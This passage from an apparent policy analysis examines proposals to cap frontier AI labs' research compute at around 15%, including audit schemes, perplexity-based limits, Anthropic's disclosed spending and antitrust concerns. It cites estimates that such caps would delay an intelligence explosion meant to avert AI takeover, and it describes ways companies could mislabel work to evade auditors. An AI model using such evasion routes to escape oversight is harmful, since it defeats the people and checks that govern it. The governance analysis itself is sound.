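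| Use of compute | Without a cap | Reduced to 20% | Reduced to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and customer requests used for training | 66% | 20% | 15% |
| Other customer requests | 19% | 51% | 54% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% | 12% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% | 12% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7% |

To meet a 15% cap, the company would have to cut its capabilities compute by 77% and almost triple the share of its compute that serves customers. It would earn something from the extra capacity if customers wanted it.

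The cap could still allow very large training runs. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s has 336 million GPU-hours in two weeks, and 15% of that is 50 million, more than the 31 million Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Over a year, the company could put 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP into a single model at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, nearly four times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The allowance also grows with the number of chips. If the company had 4.3 times as many, 15% of them would provide as much research compute as 64% of the original number.

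The cap's effect also depends on the period over which a regulator measures the share. If the cap applied to the annual average, the company could continue at 64% for 12 weeks and do no capabilities research for the rest of the year. Applying it to each two-week report would prevent this but make it harder to schedule a large run that needs most of the company's chips at once.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to prepare a more durable policy, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

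Figures in ChinaTalk suggest a shorter delay. It cites an estimate that the leading American developers' sixteenfold advantage in compute should put them about 13 months ahead of Chinese developers. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of the total would cause a delay of about seven months. The comparison is crude because it counts only a one-time delay, whereas slower research would also delay the AI systems that speed up later research.

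### Counting hours and judging purposes

A GPU that works on a research job for an hour adds one GPU-hour to the log, whether it runs at 20% utilisation or 60%. The company doesn't have to calculate FLOP, choose between model FLOP and hardware FLOP, or explain why its software is slow. But a company that raised utilisation from 30% to 45% would get 50% more computation from the same allowance. A cap in GPU-hours therefore rewards more efficient research code, and the auditor would see no change in the reported share.

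Reviewers also have to decide what each job was for. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) had already warned that, without a standard method, companies face complex questions about which activities to count. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This includes data generation, training, experiments with algorithms, and internal use of AI models to support any of these. They admit they cannot define the category precisely.

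If a company's coding agent spends a night repairing software that both the safety and training teams use, the strict definition counts all of that time as capabilities work. The company would prefer to call it safety research. The chip's activity would look the same under either label, so a reviewer would have to read the code and ask who uses it.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the same project, tried to avoid this judgement. It suggested that companies spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on "transparent" safety work, leaving at most 5% for private research and everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work, so auditors would check whether it had been published instead of judging its purpose. A company would have little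 reason to develop a valuable new training method as part of this work if its competitors could immediately copy it.

### Auditing a company with a reason to cheat

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives the auditor two tasks, which are to check that the company used its visible chips as it claims and to make sure that it has no hidden ones. Compute accounting with outside sensors involves the same two tasks, but verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) starts from the company's own logs and relies on an auditor with access to its internal systems.

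Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without their knowledge. Dean and Larsen also worry about evasion that needs no explicit lie, such as moving research to outside compute or classifying capabilities work as something else. For instance, a company could use a model rented from a competitor to do its research, and the hours would appear in the competitor's log as service to a customer.

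One of their safeguards is to publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Suppose such projects take 12% of the company's compute, and a twelfth of that is really capabilities work. The chance that a sample of 30 includes some of it is

1 − (11/12)^30 ≈ 93%

Over several reports, the sample would almost certainly include the mislabelled work, but someone would still have to recognise it from a description that the company had reason to make sound harmless.

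Dean and Larsen estimate that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. No AI company appears to have undergone such an audit, so this figure is a forecast rather than an observed error rate. It needs testing with people who try to deceive the auditor.

If the 6% is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. To be sure that true use stayed within the 15% cap, a regulator could accept a reported share of no more than 9%. If the 6% is instead relative to the reported figure, true use would be at most 15.9%, and the regulator would need hardly any safety margin.

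### Delayed training runs and unused software progress

Lifland argues for capping research compute as well as delaying training runs, because researchers keep finding better methods while they wait. This creates a "software overhang", a stock of improvements that no large model has yet used. When regulators approve a run, capabilities could jump. In the meantime, Chinese developers could steal the methods, or the methods could spread in other ways.

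Suppose regulators delay a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP by a year, during which better software cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three, the annual rate cited in MIRI's draft. A meter would still show 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the delayed run, but the run would achieve what would have taken 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year earlier.

A cap on research compute slows software progress only if that progress depends on having a lot of compute, and some important advances needed very little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, took 6.22 × 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation could do in about 440 hours. It lists the compute as negligible for ZeRO, which splits a model's parameters and the values used to update them across the memory of many chips. A company with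 50 million GPU-hours every two weeks could easily do such work under a 15% cap. It would have to give up some large-scale tests and some less promising ideas, so how much the cap slows progress depends on how much progress comes from those.

### Perplexity as an alternative

Another option is to measure the model instead of the chips. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and agree not to cross certain limits until they had better ways to monitor AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. A lower score means better predictions.

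OpenAI published scores for its models on its internal codebase. The last column below converts the scores into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
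| OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Perplexity reflects software progress that a FLOP total misses, because it falls when a new method produces a better model with the same compute. According to the newsletter thezvi, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, said in a personal capacity that perplexity is a better guide than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

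OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity misses progress made after pre-training. Reasoning at length before answering greatly improves what a model can do but does not lower its perplexity. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, as thezvi points out, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Almost none of that progress would have counted toward a limit based on perplexity alone.

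Different developers' scores are also hard to compare because their tokens can differ in length, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies might have to report bits per byte, which would be 0.29 for both models. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and both companies divide text in the same way.

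The choice of test data is another problem. A developer who wanted to stay above a limit could leave some code out of pre-training, score worse on a test made of code, and teach the model to program afterwards. OpenAI also doesn't know the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score may bring larger gains in capability, so a limit would need several decimal places. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The article adds that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

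A perplexity limit would still require accounting for chips. A company could report an acceptable score for one model while training a better one elsewhere, and an auditor would have to know about all its large runs to rule this out.

### What companies have proposed and disclosed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Instead of capping compute, he prefers to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei does not say what they should be. Before the essay appeared, Thezvi had criticised Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming a specific measure.

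IFP, a think tank, proposes that policymakers specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a threshold were crossed, policymakers would encourage companies to shift resources to other uses, such as running existing models for users.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work. Enforcing this would require some of the same records as VCAD, because an auditor would have to know which models employees and agents were using and whether each job was for safety or capabilities. Lifland had argued earlier in November that even rules without a compute limit need this kind of accounting.

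As of early December 2026, no company appears to have agreed to publish verified compute allocations. The closest disclosure is Anthropic's IPO filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing's figures that at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Amount | Share |
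|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access, at most | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $5.93 billion | 66% |
| Total compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 100% |

This is close to Dean and Larsen's example, but the filing's figures are in dollars, not GPU-hours, and the 66% includes safety research. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. It says customers want more compute than it can supply, so it might be able to sell some of the capacity a research cap would free.

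Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their allocations where a false statement has legal consequences, eventually in financial reports. The legal risk would make the figures more credible, but it can discourage companies from publishing them voluntarily. Thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to release its perplexity scores in November because it was in the quiet period after its listing, which lasts until 14 December, and investors could sue over information missing from the filing.

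Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In a later commentary, thezvi says the access has so far fallen short, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A VCAD auditor would face the same difficulty, since checking the purpose of a research job means reading its code.

### Joint caps and competition law

A company that caps its research alone may fall behind competitors that do not. An agreement among several companies would reduce that risk but could break American competition law. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as a restriction on output under the Sherman Act. If the court found that the pact's sole purpose was to restrict production, the pact would be automatically illegal, and a safety justification would be unlikely to change that. If the restriction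 was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

Companies that agreed on a 15% cap could argue that they were increasing output, because they would have more compute for customers. But they would also be agreeing to develop new models more slowly, and Holland & Knight counts limits on the pace of production as output restrictions. Existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of the competition rules.

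Companies could avoid most of this risk by agreeing on how to measure compute while each decides its own cap. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes a promise to slow down together from joint safety research by companies that set their own timelines. Larsen and Dean hope that verified disclosures would let a company prove its restraint and put pressure on others to follow. If the others did not follow, Congress could impose the same cap on every company.
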